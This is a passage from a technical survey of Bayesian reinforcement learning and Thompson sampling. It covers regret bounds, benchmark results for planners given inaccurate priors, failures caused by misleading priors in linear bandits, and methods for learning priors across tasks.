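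An agent with logarithmic regret can still fail to find the best arm. Lattimore estimates that the chance of it losing reward round after round is of order log(*T*)/*T*. An agent that fails this way loses reward in proportion to *T*, so the expected loss is logarithmic. In Kolter and Ng's construction, the chance of failure stays above 0.15 however long the agent runs. The agent in the known-arm example behaved more like Lattimore's, since its chance of abandoning a good arm shrank as the discount factor approached one.

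A discounting agent is in the same position as one with a short lookahead. Lattimore points out that discounting corresponds to an exponential prior over an unknown horizon, and thinks such an agent is unlikely to have regret guarantees that hold at all times.

### What a confident prior costs

The other assumption behind Lattimore's bound is the flat prior, which favours no arm and is soon outweighed by data. For any other Gaussian prior with non-zero variances, the theorem guarantees only that, as *T* tends to infinity, regret divided by log *T* stays below a constant times the sum of the 1/Δ<sub>i</sub>. This guarantee describes a series of agents, each of which knows that it has a longer horizon than the one before, rather than one agent that keeps running. It gives no bound on the regret of a particular agent with a particular *T*.

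A short calculation shows how long the horizon may have to be. Let one arm's payoff be known, and let the prior mean of the other arm lie *k* prior standard deviations below it. Suppose again, generously, that one pull reveals the uncertain arm's true mean. Measured in prior standard deviations, that pull costs *k* on average, and the information gains φ(*k*) − *k*(1 − Φ(*k*)) in each later round, where φ is the standard normal density. The agent tries the arm only if

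$$(T-1)\,\big[\varphi(k) - k\,(1-\Phi(k))\big] > k.$$

For *k* = 3 this takes about 7,900 rounds, for *k* = 4 about 560,000, and for *k* = 5 about 94 million. With fewer rounds the agent never tries the arm, even if it is the better one.

Lattimore regards results of this kind as unavoidable. If a prior gives the agent unusually low regret when one arm is best, the agent's regret must be significantly higher when another arm is best.

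One response is to give up on exact Bayes-optimality and explore enough to outweigh the prior. *EUBRL* proposes an algorithm, also called EUBRL, that replaces the reward in the averaged MDP with

$$(1-P_U)\,\hat r + P_U\,\mathcal{E},$$

where r̂ is the expected reward under the current belief, ℰ measures how uncertain the agent is about the action, and *P<sub>U</sub>* is ℰ divided by its maximum. An uncertain agent thus acts mainly to learn and a confident one mainly to earn. A scaling factor η sets the size of ℰ.

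The theorem covers priors whose pull on the agent's estimates fades in proportion to 1/*n* while ℰ falls as 1/√*n*. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring logarithms, regret after *T* steps is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|T}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + (1+\Lambda_T)\frac{|S|^2|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \Lambda_R\frac{|S||A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term matches the minimax rate, the best worst-case guarantee any algorithm can achieve, and it dominates when *T* is large. The prior enters only through Λ<sub>T</sub> for transitions and Λ<sub>R</sub> for rewards. For a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, Λ<sub>T</sub> is the number of pseudo-counts for each possible next state. A strong wrong prior therefore adds a loss proportional to its strength, but this loss stops growing with time. The guarantee requires the designer to choose a large enough η,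 and a stronger prior requires a larger one.

With η fixed at 1, the guarantee can fail. In *EUBRL*'s Theorem 5, both arms of a Bernoulli bandit have the prior Beta(*a*,*a*) with a large *a*, so the agent is confident that each arm gives a reward about half the time. It chooses its first arm by a coin toss. If it picks the worse arm, and that arm gives a reward more than 5/16 of the time, the agent will almost certainly keep playing it forever. The overall probability of endless errors is therefore just under one half.

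This result depends heavily on the scoring rule. With *a* = 100, the untried arm has the maximum uncertainty, so its expected reward of 0.5 gets no weight and its score is just ℰ, or 0.0012. The other arm scores 0.0037 even if its first play was a failure. Suppose that arm has a mean reward of 0.4 and the untried arm 0.6. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior would switch as soon as failures outnumbered successes, because the untried arm would then have both the higher expected reward and the greater uncertainty. The proof also sets ℰ to the posterior variance, which falls as 1/*n* and so is outside the class of priors and uncertainty measures the regret theorem covers. Theorem 5 is therefore better evidence about this algorithm with a badly chosen setting than about Bayes-optimal exploration.

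### Planners tested with inaccurate priors

None of these bounds gives a realistic estimate of how much reward a planner loses, because their constants are very large or unspecified. Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss directly. They drew many MDPs from a test distribution and gave each planner either that distribution as its prior or an inaccurate, uniform prior with one pseudo-count for every possible transition.

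Two of their three test problems were a variant of the five-state chain and a five-by-five grid in which the agent earns a reward for reaching the opposite corner. BAMCP, the planner from *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, and BFS3 both search a tree of possible future beliefs. SBOSS merges MDPs drawn from the posterior, much as BOSS does. OPPS-DS takes a different route and tests many simple exploration formulas on MDPs drawn from the prior before it starts. The ε-greedy agent plans with its current estimate of the MDP and acts at random with probability ε. The scores are average discounted rewards, with the best parameter settings for each algorithm:

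| Algorithm | Chain, accurate prior | Chain, inaccurate prior | Grid, accurate prior | Grid, inaccurate prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 31.12 | 31.67 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| ε-greedy | 40.62 | 37.69 | 6.90 | 0.63 |
| BAMCP | 35.56 | 33.87 | 6.43 | 0.51 |
| BFS3 | 39.84 | 36.87 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| SBOSS | 35.90 | 38.77 | 4.50 | 0.29 |
| BEB | 41.72 | 38.34 | 6.76 | 0.29 |
| OPPS-DS | 42.47 | 39.29 | 7.03 | 1.09 |

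In the chain, BEB and OPPS-DS lost about a third of their advantage over random actions when given the inaccurate prior, and BAMCP lost about half. In the grid, BAMCP lost 95 per cent of its advantage and BEB lost nearly all of it.

The number of states probably explains much of the difference. In the grid, the uniform prior treats each of the 25 cells as an equally likely result of any move. After ten tries of an action, the 25 pseudo-counts still make up 71 per cent of the agent's estimate, whereas the chain's five pseudo-counts make up 33 per cent. A grid agent also earns nothing until it reaches the corner, while even an agent acting at random earns a good deal in the chain.

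These scores measure approximate planners, not the Bayes-optimal policy. In the chain, BAMCP with the correct prior scored about five points less than the ε-greedy agent, whose best setting there was ε = 0, meaning no deliberate exploration. That gap is three times as large as the drop in BAMCP's score when it switched to the inaccurate prior. SBOSS scored higher with the inaccurate prior than with the correct one, although the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap.

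Kolter and Ng also varied the prior in their simulations of the chain. BEB performed well with weak priors but worse with a uniform prior worth 25 observations per action. Kolter and Ng attribute this to the prior being a poor model of the chain and to its pseudo-counts shrinking the exploration bonus. With β = 2.5, the bonus for an untried action starts at about 0.10 instead of 2.5, so the agent has less incentive to collect the data that would correct the model.

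More cautious algorithms suffer less from this problem. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (Kawaguchi and Araya-López, 2013) compared several algorithms on the chain over 1,000 steps, in which the best policy earns about 368. With a very weak uniform prior and tuned parameters, the paper's own algorithm POT, the greediest of those compared, earned 347.5, followed by BOLT with 345.7 and BEB with 342.3. VBRB, a PAC-MDP algorithm whose bonus depends on the posterior variance, came last with 326.4. When the uniform prior was given more weight, the order reversed, and VBRB did best and POT worst. The paper suggests choosing a greedier algorithm when the designer trusts the prior or keeps it weak. It also notes that excessive exploration loses little reward on the chain, so VBRB's caution may reduce its reward more in other environments.

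## How much does a wrong prior cost Thompson sampling?

Thompson sampling plays each arm with a probability equal to its current belief that the arm is the best, so an arm that keeps some chance of being the best will eventually be tried again. A Bayes-optimal agent drops an arm for good when the expected loss of reward from another try outweighs the value of the information, but Thompson sampling never makes that comparison. A wrong prior therefore causes a delay rather than a permanent mistake, although the delay can be very long.

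In the known-arm example, the agent chooses between an arm with a known reward of 0.5 and a second arm that gives either 0.7 or 0.3. With a prior of 0.05 that the second arm is good and a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it. A Thompson sampler with the same prior tries it with probability 0.05 in each round, so it plays the known arm 19 times on average before the first try. If the second arm is good, the sampler loses an average of 3.8 units of reward over those rounds.

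A success shortens the next wait to about 8 rounds on average, and a failure lengthens it to about 44. A good arm succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so the average wait is 0.7 × 8.1 + 0.3 × 44.3, or about 19 rounds again. Most runs soon settle on the good arm, but in a few, early failures lead to long waits. The chance that failures ever outnumber successes by five is about 1.4 per cent, but when that happens the sampler waits about 1,300 rounds before trying the arm again. Averaged over all runs, the sampler loses roughly 60 units in 10,000 rounds, while an agent that never tries the good arm loses 2,000.

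### The guarantee for a correct prior

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that for *K* arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and for any prior whatever, the Bayes regret satisfies

$$\bar{R}_T \le 14\sqrt{KT}.$$

The prior may be lopsided, or may link the arms so that playing one gives information about another. Only the constant can be improved, because for some priors every algorithm has a Bayes regret of at least √(*KT*)/20.

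The proof relies on the fact that, given the data so far, the true environment and the one the sampler draws have the same distribution. Any upper confidence bound computed from the data is therefore as high, on average, for the arm the sampler plays as for the arm that is actually best. The rest of the proof adds up how far these bounds lie from the true means.

That fact holds only if the environment is drawn from the prior. For a fixed environment with prior weight *p*, a crude way to turn the Bayes regret bound into a frequentist one is to divide it by *p*. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and *p* = 0.01, this gives a bound of about 198,000, which is useless because regret can't exceed 10,000.

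### Two arms and two models

Liu and Li found the true dependence on *p* in the smallest interesting case. The agent has two arms and considers two models, each of which fixes the reward distributions of both arms. The first model is true and has prior weight *p*. A constant *s* limits how informative one reward can be: no reward is more than *s* times as likely under one model as under the other. (In the known-arm example, *s* is 7/3.) The frequentist regret of Thompson sampling is then

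$$R_T = O\!\left(s\sqrt{T/p}\right) \quad\text{for any } p, \qquad R_T = O\!\left(s^4\sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\right) \quad\text{if } p \ge 1 - \frac{1}{8s^2}.$$

Both bounds have matching lower bounds. For small *p*, the hard case has a known arm that gives a reward half the time and a second arm that gives one with probability 1/2 + Δ if the first model is true and 1/2 − Δ otherwise, with Δ = 1/√(8*pT*). The sampler can't detect such a small gap quickly, and the lost reward adds up. For large *p*, the known arm is better in the hard case, and the sampler loses reward by checking the other.

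| Prior weight on the truth | Formula | Order of worst-case regret for *T* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | √(*T*/*p*) | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | √(*T*/*p*) | 141 |
| 0.99 | √((1−*p*)*T*) | 10 |

These figures show how regret scales and are not forecasts. In the hard case for *p* = 0.01, the gap Δ is about 0.035, so even an agent that always plays the worse arm loses only 354, and the theorem guarantees a loss of only about 4. The worst case also uses a gap chosen for the given *p* and *T*, whereas the known-arm example has a fixed gap of 0.2. Its average loss of 60 is far below the corresponding √(*T*/*p*) of 447.

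The table still gives a sense of when a confident prior helps. If the constants were equal, a designer who puts prior probability 0.99 on a favourite model would have to be right about 87 per cent of the time to do better than with even odds.

Once *p* falls below 1/*T*, the first bound exceeds *T* and guarantees nothing. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example in this range. Safe arms give a reward half the time, and there is a substantial chance that some risky arm gives one three quarters of the time, but the prior assigns each risky arm only a 1/*T*² chance of being that good. With 10,000 rounds and one risky arm, the sampler has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever trying it. If the arm is good, the expected loss is nearly the 2,500 units the sampler would lose by never trying it.

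### Why the posterior rarely abandons the truth

Liu and Li's proof uses a property of Bayes' rule. Let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the posterior probability of the true model θ* at round *t*. Then 1/*p<sub>t</sub>* is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next observation equals its current value.

To see why, suppose the agent plays arm *i* and receives reward *x*, and write ℓ<sub>i</sub>(*x*|η) for the probability of that reward under model η. Bayes' rule gives

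$$\frac{1}{p_{t+1}(\theta^*)} = \frac{\sum_\eta p_t(\eta)\,\ell_i(x\mid\eta)}{p_t(\theta^*)\,\ell_i(x\mid\theta^*)}.$$

Because the true model generates the reward, taking the expectation means multiplying by ℓ<sub>i</sub>(*x*|θ*) and summing over *x*, which cancels the same factor in the denominator. Each model's probabilities add up to one, as do the posterior weights, so the result is 1/*p<sub>t</sub>*(θ*) for any arm. In the known-arm example, the average wait before the next try is 1/*p<sub>t</sub>* − 1, and its expectation therefore stays at 19.

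A quantity that is never negative and has a constant expectation can't often become very large. If the prior puts *p* = 0.01 on the truth, the expected value of 1/*p<sub>t</sub>* stays at 100, so the chance that the posterior ever falls to 0.0001 is at most 1 per cent. In general, the chance that it ever falls to *B* is at most *B*/*p*. The same argument, applied to the odds against the truth, shows that a sampler that starts with 0.99 on the truth has at most about a 1 per cent chance of ever dropping to even odds.

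The regret bound comes from tracking the posterior until it either rises to 3*p*/2 or falls to *B*. This takes at most on the order of 1/(*B*Δ²) rounds, where Δ now denotes the difference in mean reward between the arms. Each round adds at most Δ to the regret, so the regret up to that point is of order 1/(*B*Δ). The posterior falls to *B* with probability at most *B*/*p*, and the regret after that is at most Δ*T*, which adds at most *B*Δ*T*/*p* to the expected regret. Choosing *B* = √(*p*/*T*)/Δ makes both contributions of order √(*T*/*p*). If the posterior rises instead, the same argument applies from the higher weight and gives a smaller bound. These bounds shrink geometrically, so their sum is also of order √(*T*/*p*). A separate argument applies once the weight reaches 1/3.

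### Is this a weakness of Thompson sampling in particular?

Liu and Li compared Thompson sampling with EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm for rewards that an adversary may choose. EXP4 follows weighted experts and gives more weight to those whose advice has earned high rewards. Each model can be treated as an expert that recommends its own best arm, with the prior setting the starting weights. A suitably tuned EXP4 then has the same worst-case dependence on *p* as Thompson sampling, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Li conjecture that no algorithm does better for any range of *p*, at least with two arms and two models. If so, the loss comes from committing to a confident prior, whichever algorithm uses it.

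Thompson sampling can work well with a continuous prior, even though *p* is then zero and the formula √(*T*/*p*) gives no finite value. Liu and Li note that for an uncountable set of models with no structure, worst-case regret grows in proportion to *T* under most of the models. But most continuous priors have a lot of structure. Under a Beta prior, a success rate of 0.70 has nearly the same consequences as 0.71, so evidence for one also supports the other, and the sampler only needs to get close to the true rate. For Bernoulli arms with uniform priors, other researchers have proved regret bounds comparable to those of UCB.

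Such guarantees don't carry over to informative priors. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), the standard frequentist bounds for Thompson sampling assume diffuse priors, which make the sampler explore every arm enough.

### Neutral priors can fail too

Even a diffuse prior must be chosen carefully when the arms have more than one unknown parameter. In *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, Honda and Takemura (2013) studied normally distributed rewards with unknown mean and variance σ². Their priors are flat in the mean and proportional to (σ²)<sup>−1−α</sup> in the variance. Setting α = −1 gives a uniform prior over σ², α = 0 gives the reference prior, and α = 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior. The last two are standard "non-informative" priors, which statisticians derive from formal rules to keep their own opinions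 out.

For every α below 0, the expected regret is at most

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i \log T}{\tfrac12\log\left(1+\Delta_i^2/\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

plus terms of lower order, where Δ<sub>i</sub> is the shortfall of arm *i*. This matches the best rate that any generally reliable algorithm can achieve for large *T*. With the Jeffreys prior, regret grows at least as fast as a power of *T*, which works out as √*T* when the sampler starts by playing each arm twice. The reference prior also misses the optimal rate, at least when the worse arm's variance is small. Honda and Takemura proved both negative results in a setting that favours the agent, which knows everything about the worse of its two arms.

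A few misleading early rewards cause the loss. Suppose the better arm's rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other arm always gives 0. If the better arm's first two rewards are −0.50 and −0.49, they are so close together that the posterior concentrates on a tiny variance and a mean near −0.495. Under the Jeffreys prior, a posterior draw for this arm has about a 1 in 39,000 chance of exceeding 0, and until one does, the sampler plays the other arm and learns nothing. Two rewards half as far apart are half as likely but make the wait four times as long, so rare runs dominate the average loss.

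The same reasoning explains why the dividing line is α = 0. Let *u* be the sum of squared deviations of the arm's first *n* rewards from their average. For small *u*, its probability density is proportional to *u*<sup>(n−3)/2</sup>, while the wait after a low average is proportional to *u*<sup>−(n−1)/2−α</sup>. The product is *u*<sup>−1−α</sup>, whose integral near zero is finite only if α is negative.

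Honda and Takemura therefore call the Jeffreys and reference priors "risky" rather than bad, since a sampler that uses them does well except in these rare runs. They may be acceptable to a designer who cares about the typical run, but a negative α is the better choice when average performance matters. The problem is not limited to normal rewards. *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models* (2023) found both priors suboptimal for rewards distributed uniformly over an unknown interval, and fixed this by truncating the parameter space as data came in. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling with Noninformative Priors for Pareto Bandits* (2023) points out that Jeffreys recommended other priors for models with several parameters.

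### Small errors in many dimensions

In a linear bandit, each action is a list of features, and its mean reward is the sum of those features, each multiplied by an unknown weight. Actions share the same weights, so playing one gives information about others. Hamidi and Bayati (2020) showed in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* that slight errors in the prior can then mislead the sampler for a time that grows exponentially with the number of weights.

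One of their examples has 3*d* weights and three fixed actions. The sampler's prior treats the weights as independent with mean 0 and variance 1, but their true mean is positive, say 0.5. The first action always has a mean reward of zero and gives no information about the weights. The second action's mean reward is minus the sum of the first *d* weights, divided by √*d*. The third action's mean reward is the same amount plus the sum of the remaining 2*d* weights, also divided by √*d*.

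With *d* = 400, the second action gives a reward of about −10 and the third about +10. The sampler starts with the second action a quarter of the time. If it then receives −10, and the noise has variance 1, its estimate for that action becomes −5. Its estimate for the third action also becomes −5, because under its prior the other 800 weights cancel out on average. In each later round, it has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of drawing weights that favour the third action, and otherwise it plays the first. With *d* = 1,600, the chance is about 1 in 8 billion.

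Over 1,200 weights, an error of only half a standard deviation per weight lowers the prior density at a typical true set of weights by a factor of about *e*<sup>150</sup>, so this is another case of a prior that puts too little probability near the truth. Hamidi and Bayati also constructed failures in which only the assumed variances are wrong. In one, the rewards contain no noise, so the data are more accurate than assumed.

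Earlier work proved a frequentist regret bound of order *d*<sup>3/2</sup>√*T* for *d* weights by widening the posterior before each draw. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) interprets this widening as sampling from a tempered posterior. The best possible rate is *d*√*T*. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke, 2025) proves that ordinary Thompson sampling reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the set of actions is smooth and strongly convex, like a ball. Small changes in the sampled weights then change the action a little, and the varied actions give information about every weight. The known failures need an action that loses reward and gives no information, as the first action does here. The 2025 bound still depends on the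 prior, because it grows with the size of the true weights and with the strength of the pull towards zero.

Making the prior wider in the first place may be cheap insurance. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, proved that the Bayes regret of Thompson sampling with a Gaussian prior is, ignoring logarithms, of order

$$\sigma d\sqrt{T} + d\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)},$$

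where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *r* the maximum length of an action's feature vector, and Tr(Σ<sub>0</sub>) the sum of the prior variances. The second term is a one-off loss while the sampler narrows down a vague prior. Earlier bounds multiplied the two effects. With ten weights, σ = *r* = 1, 10,000 rounds and a prior standard deviation of 10 for each weight, the new formula gives about 1,300 and the older one about 32,000. The theorem still assumes a correct prior, so it shows that uncertainty is affordable when it is justified, and only suggests that the same holds for a prior that is wider than it needs to be.

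### Posterior sampling in MDPs

For correct priors, the theory for MDPs now matches the theory for bandits. Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary posterior sampling over *N* episodes of *H* steps each has Bayes regret of order √(|*S*||*A*|*H*³*N*) under any prior, for large *N* and up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible worst-case rate. As in Bubeck and Liu's proof, the argument requires the true MDP and the sampled one to have the same distribution given the data.

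Much less is known about a fixed MDP. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has proved a worst-case frequentist bound for the unmodified algorithm. The paper proves logarithmic regret for a variant that starts from uniform priors. In each episode, the variant draws an MDP from the posterior and checks whether the best policy for that MDP is also optimal for the transition and reward frequencies observed so far. If it is, the variant follows the policy that is best for the observed frequencies. Otherwise, it explores with a separate, fixed policy that has some chance of trying every action in every state. This helps because in some MDPs the best policy for a sampled model collects information very slowly.

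Gopalan and Mannor (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, allowed much more general priors and an agent that never restarts. With high probability, their sampler takes a suboptimal action only a logarithmic number of times. The theorem requires the prior to put enough probability near the true MDP, and the agent to keep returning to its starting state under every policy it might sample. *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (2023) reports average regret that falls as fast as 1/*T* if every candidate MDP has positive prior weight, again under assumptions that make the agent return regularly to a particular state. None of these theorems gives an MDP counterpart of √(*T*/*p*).

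The requirement to return matters because it rules out traps, which are states from which lost reward can never be recovered. In a bandit, Thompson sampling benefits from eventually trying every action that could be best under its posterior. But suppose an action leads into a trap, and the prior gives a probability of 0.05 to a false model in which that action is best. If no earlier observation changes that probability, the sampler will take the action within 20 draws on average. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior would weigh the possible loss first and might never take the action.

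## How much reward is lost when the prior is learned from earlier tasks?

An agent that faces many similar tasks can estimate its prior from them instead of relying on a designer's guess. This is a form of meta-learning, which means learning across tasks to do better on the next one. For the news site whose readers soon leave, each reader is a separate bandit problem that lasts only *H* rounds. The site can use past readers to estimate the unknown distribution *P* of readers' tastes, then use the estimate *P′* as its prior for the next reader.

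The estimate of *P* always contains some error. The reward lost to that error is how much more the agent would earn if it ran the same algorithm with *P* itself as its prior.

### A loss that grows with the square of the horizon

Simchowitz and colleagues measure the error in a prior by its total variation distance from the correct one,

$$\varepsilon = \sup_{E}\, |P(E) - P'(E)|,$$

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event *E*. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the uniform prior and the sceptical Beta(1,3) prior, the event with the largest difference is a success rate below 0.423. Its probability is 0.423 under the first and 0.808 under the second, so the distance is 0.385.

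Let *B* be the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of the best and worst arms. The expected reward per task of Thompson sampling with the prior *P′* then differs from that of Thompson sampling with the correct prior by at most

$$2H^2 \varepsilon B.$$

This holds for any two priors and any number of arms. With ε = 0.005 and *B* = 1, the loss is at most 1 unit out of a possible 10 when *H* = 10. When *H* = 100, the bound is 100 units, which is all the reward available. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2*H*), so it is useful only for priors that are already nearly correct. Liu and Li's √(*T*/*p*) bound grows more slowly with the horizon, but it covers only two arms and two models.

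The proof compares two samplers, one with each prior, on the same task. As long as they have seen the same data, we can match their random draws so that the probability that they pick different arms is at most the distance between their posteriors. Averaged over the data that the correct sampler sees, this distance is at most 2ε, although unusual data can push the posteriors much further apart than the priors were. Each round therefore adds at most 2ε to the probability that the samplers have diverged, for a total of at most 2*H*ε. Once they diverge, the wrong prior can reduce the reward by at most *B* in each of *H* rounds. Multiplying 2*H*ε by *BH* gives the bound.

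In the worst case, the loss does grow with the square of *H*. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a bandit with a very large number of ordinary arms, one of which gives a reward of almost 1 while the rest give almost nothing. An extra arm gives 1 with probability ε. Otherwise it gives a tiny reward whose exact size identifies the good ordinary arm. In each round, a sampler with the correct prior has a chance of about ε of trying the extra arm because it might be the best. It can then choose the best arm and receive about 1 in every remaining round. The wrong prior differs only in assigning zero probability to the extra arm being best, so a sampler using it never tries that arm. The loss is about *H*²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound. With *H* = 100 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 0.5 units.

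### Algorithms that react abruptly to the prior

The bound extends to other algorithms whose behaviour changes smoothly with their beliefs. Simchowitz and colleagues call an algorithm *n*-Monte Carlo if, after any history, replacing its posterior with one at distance *d* changes the distribution of its next action by at most *nd*. The maximum loss for such an algorithm is 2*nH*²ε*B*. Thompson sampling has *n* = 1, and a variant that draws *k* environments and plays the arm with the highest mean reward in any of them has *n* = *k*.

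For algorithms that look ahead, *n* can be very large. The knowledge gradient algorithm plays the arm whose result would most improve the next decision. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a 20-arm version that draws ten samples at each of two stages, for which their formula gives *n* = 4,600. Even for ten rounds, the bound is then informative only if ε is below about 1 in 92,000.

Some algorithms have no finite *n*. Simchowitz and colleagues describe one that always plays a certain arm if the prior gives it any chance of being the best. Raising this probability from zero to one in a million changes every action. The exact Bayes-optimal policy can also change abruptly. In the known-arm example with a discount factor of 0.9, it tries the uncertain arm if the prior probability that the arm is good is just above 0.23, and never tries it if the probability is just below.

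But an abrupt change in behaviour need not cause a large loss. An exact Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed horizon has a better bound than the one for Thompson sampling. The regret of any policy in any one environment lies between 0 and *BH*, so averaging it over *P′* instead of *P* changes the result by at most ε*BH*. The agent's policy has the lowest average regret under *P′*, so its average regret under *P* exceeds the lowest possible by at most 2ε*BH*. With ε = 0.005, *B* = 1 and *H* = 100, this bound is 1 unit out of 100.

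In the worst-case bandit, a Bayes-optimal agent with the wrong prior would play the extra arm in the first round, because the information is worth far more than the reward the agent gives up. The Thompson sampler with the correct prior gets the same information only if it happens to play the arm for another reason. Since exact planning is rarely feasible, the better bound is mostly of theoretical interest.

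The proof for *n*-Monte Carlo algorithms does not require the environment to be a bandit. Simchowitz and colleagues extend it to Bayesian versions of partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which actions change a state that the agent observes only indirectly. If the expected reward in each step stays within a range of width *B*, the loss is again at most 2*nH*²ε*B*. This bound also covers environments with traps, because its second factor of *H* already accounts for one wrong action ruining every later round. However, estimating the prior may take far more data in a POMDP than in a bandit.

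### How many tasks it takes to learn a prior

Simchowitz and colleagues also calculated how many tasks are enough to bring the estimate within a distance ε of the truth. For *K* arms with independent Beta priors, the number is proportional to *K*²/ε², ignoring logarithms. For a Gaussian prior with unknown correlations between the arms, it is proportional to *K*⁴/ε².

The agent must play an arm at least twice in the same task to learn how much its success rate varies between tasks. On a single play, Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both produce a success half the time, even though the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the first and are mostly close to 0.5 under the second.

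Longer tasks need a more accurate prior. To keep 2*H*²ε*B* fixed, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/*H*², so the number of earlier tasks needed grows as *H*⁴. Doubling the length of the tasks multiplies the number needed by 16. These are worst-case figures, and simulations suggest that far fewer tasks are often enough.

In one simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on tasks with six arms and ten rounds each. The arms' mean rewards were drawn from a Gaussian prior with a mean of 0.5 for the first arm, 0.1 for the fourth and 0 for the others. Each arm's mean reward had a prior variance of 1, and the reward noise also had variance 1. The correlation was 0.9 between any two of the first three arms and between any two of the last three. They ran the algorithm with the correct prior, with a wrong prior that set all means and correlations to zero, and with two learned priors,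 one in which only the means were estimated and one in which both the means and the covariance were.

Both learned priors soon outperformed the wrong one. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the prior with a learned covariance did about as well as the correct prior, while the one with only learned means levelled off at a much lower reward. Ten rounds are too few to test six arms separately, so it helps to know which arms resemble each other. Suppose the first arm's first reward is 1 unit higher than expected. A sampler whose prior includes the correlations raises its estimate by 0.50 for that arm and by 0.45 for each of the next two, while one whose prior treats the arms as independent leaves its estimates for the other arms unchanged.

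However, the agent lost a lot of reward in the 5,000 exploratory tasks. It played at random in them, which earns 1 unit per task on average, whereas always playing the first arm would earn 5. The published learning curves also use whichever exploration length was best at each point in time, and a designer couldn't have known those lengths in advance.

Even with a correct prior, an algorithm can lose reward if it chooses arms without considering what they would reveal. A second simulation had 20 arms and 16 possible patterns of rewards. Four of the arms never gave large rewards but could quickly reveal which pattern was present. Thompson sampling never played them, because none was the best arm in any pattern it might draw. The knowledge gradient algorithm played them first. With the correct prior, it earned much more than Thompson sampling did with any prior, and with a learned prior it earned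 nearly as much as with the correct one.

### Uncertainty about the prior itself

These learners explored for a while and then fixed their prior. Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, instead use Thompson sampling at two levels. Their algorithm, MetaTS, starts from a meta-prior, a probability distribution over possible priors. For each task, it draws one prior from the meta-prior, runs ordinary Thompson sampling with that prior until the task ends, and then updates the meta-prior by Bayes' rule.

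In one test, the success rates of two arms are drawn from Beta(6,2) and Beta(2,6), or the other way round, and MetaTS starts by treating the two arrangements as equally likely. If it plays the first arm ten times in the first task and gets eight successes, those results alone raise the odds in favour of the first arrangement to about 20 to 1. The test ran for 20 tasks of 200 rounds each, and after a few tasks MetaTS approached the performance of a sampler with the correct prior. This was an easy test because the agent knew both candidate priors exactly, but the results were similar for Gaussian and linear bandits with a continuous range of candidates.

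For Gaussian rewards, Kveton and colleagues proved that the regret of MetaTS over *m* tasks is at most the bound for a sampler with the correct prior, plus a term of order *KH*²√*m* for learning the prior. Averaged over the tasks, this term falls as 1/√*m*. The bound is far too loose to explain the simulations. In the two-armed Gaussian test, ignoring constants, it would take nearly 100 million tasks for the MetaTS bound to become lower than the bound for a sampler that doesn't learn its prior.

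The proof also requires the agent to play every arm once at the end of each task. Otherwise, a sampler whose prior undervalues an arm might rarely play it in any task, and incomplete learning could recur. Kveton and colleagues knew of no lower bound on how often a sampler with a wrong prior plays each arm.

MetaTS has another weakness: it uses one drawn prior for a whole task. In the Gaussian test, an arm's mean reward varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1 around an unknown centre, and the meta-prior gives that centre a standard deviation of 0.5. The first centre that MetaTS draws can easily be wrong by 0.5. Given the noise in the rewards, the drawn prior has the same weight as 100 observations, so the error can persist for much of the task.

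AdaTS, the algorithm from *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021), averages over the candidate priors instead of drawing one. In the same test, its prior for the first task would have a standard deviation of 0.51, which would shrink towards 0.1 as the agent learned the centre. The agent therefore becomes confident only as evidence accumulates. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits*, Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021) analyse a similar method for hierarchical priors, in which a distribution over priors links all the tasks. Their agent can work on tasks in parallel as well as in sequence.

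A distribution over priors, or meta-prior, can be wrong just as a single prior can. MetaTS's guarantee assumes that the meta-prior is correct, but in simulations a wrong one did little harm to either MetaTS or AdaTS. One likely reason is that every task provides evidence about the shared prior, while evidence about a particular environment comes only from its own task.

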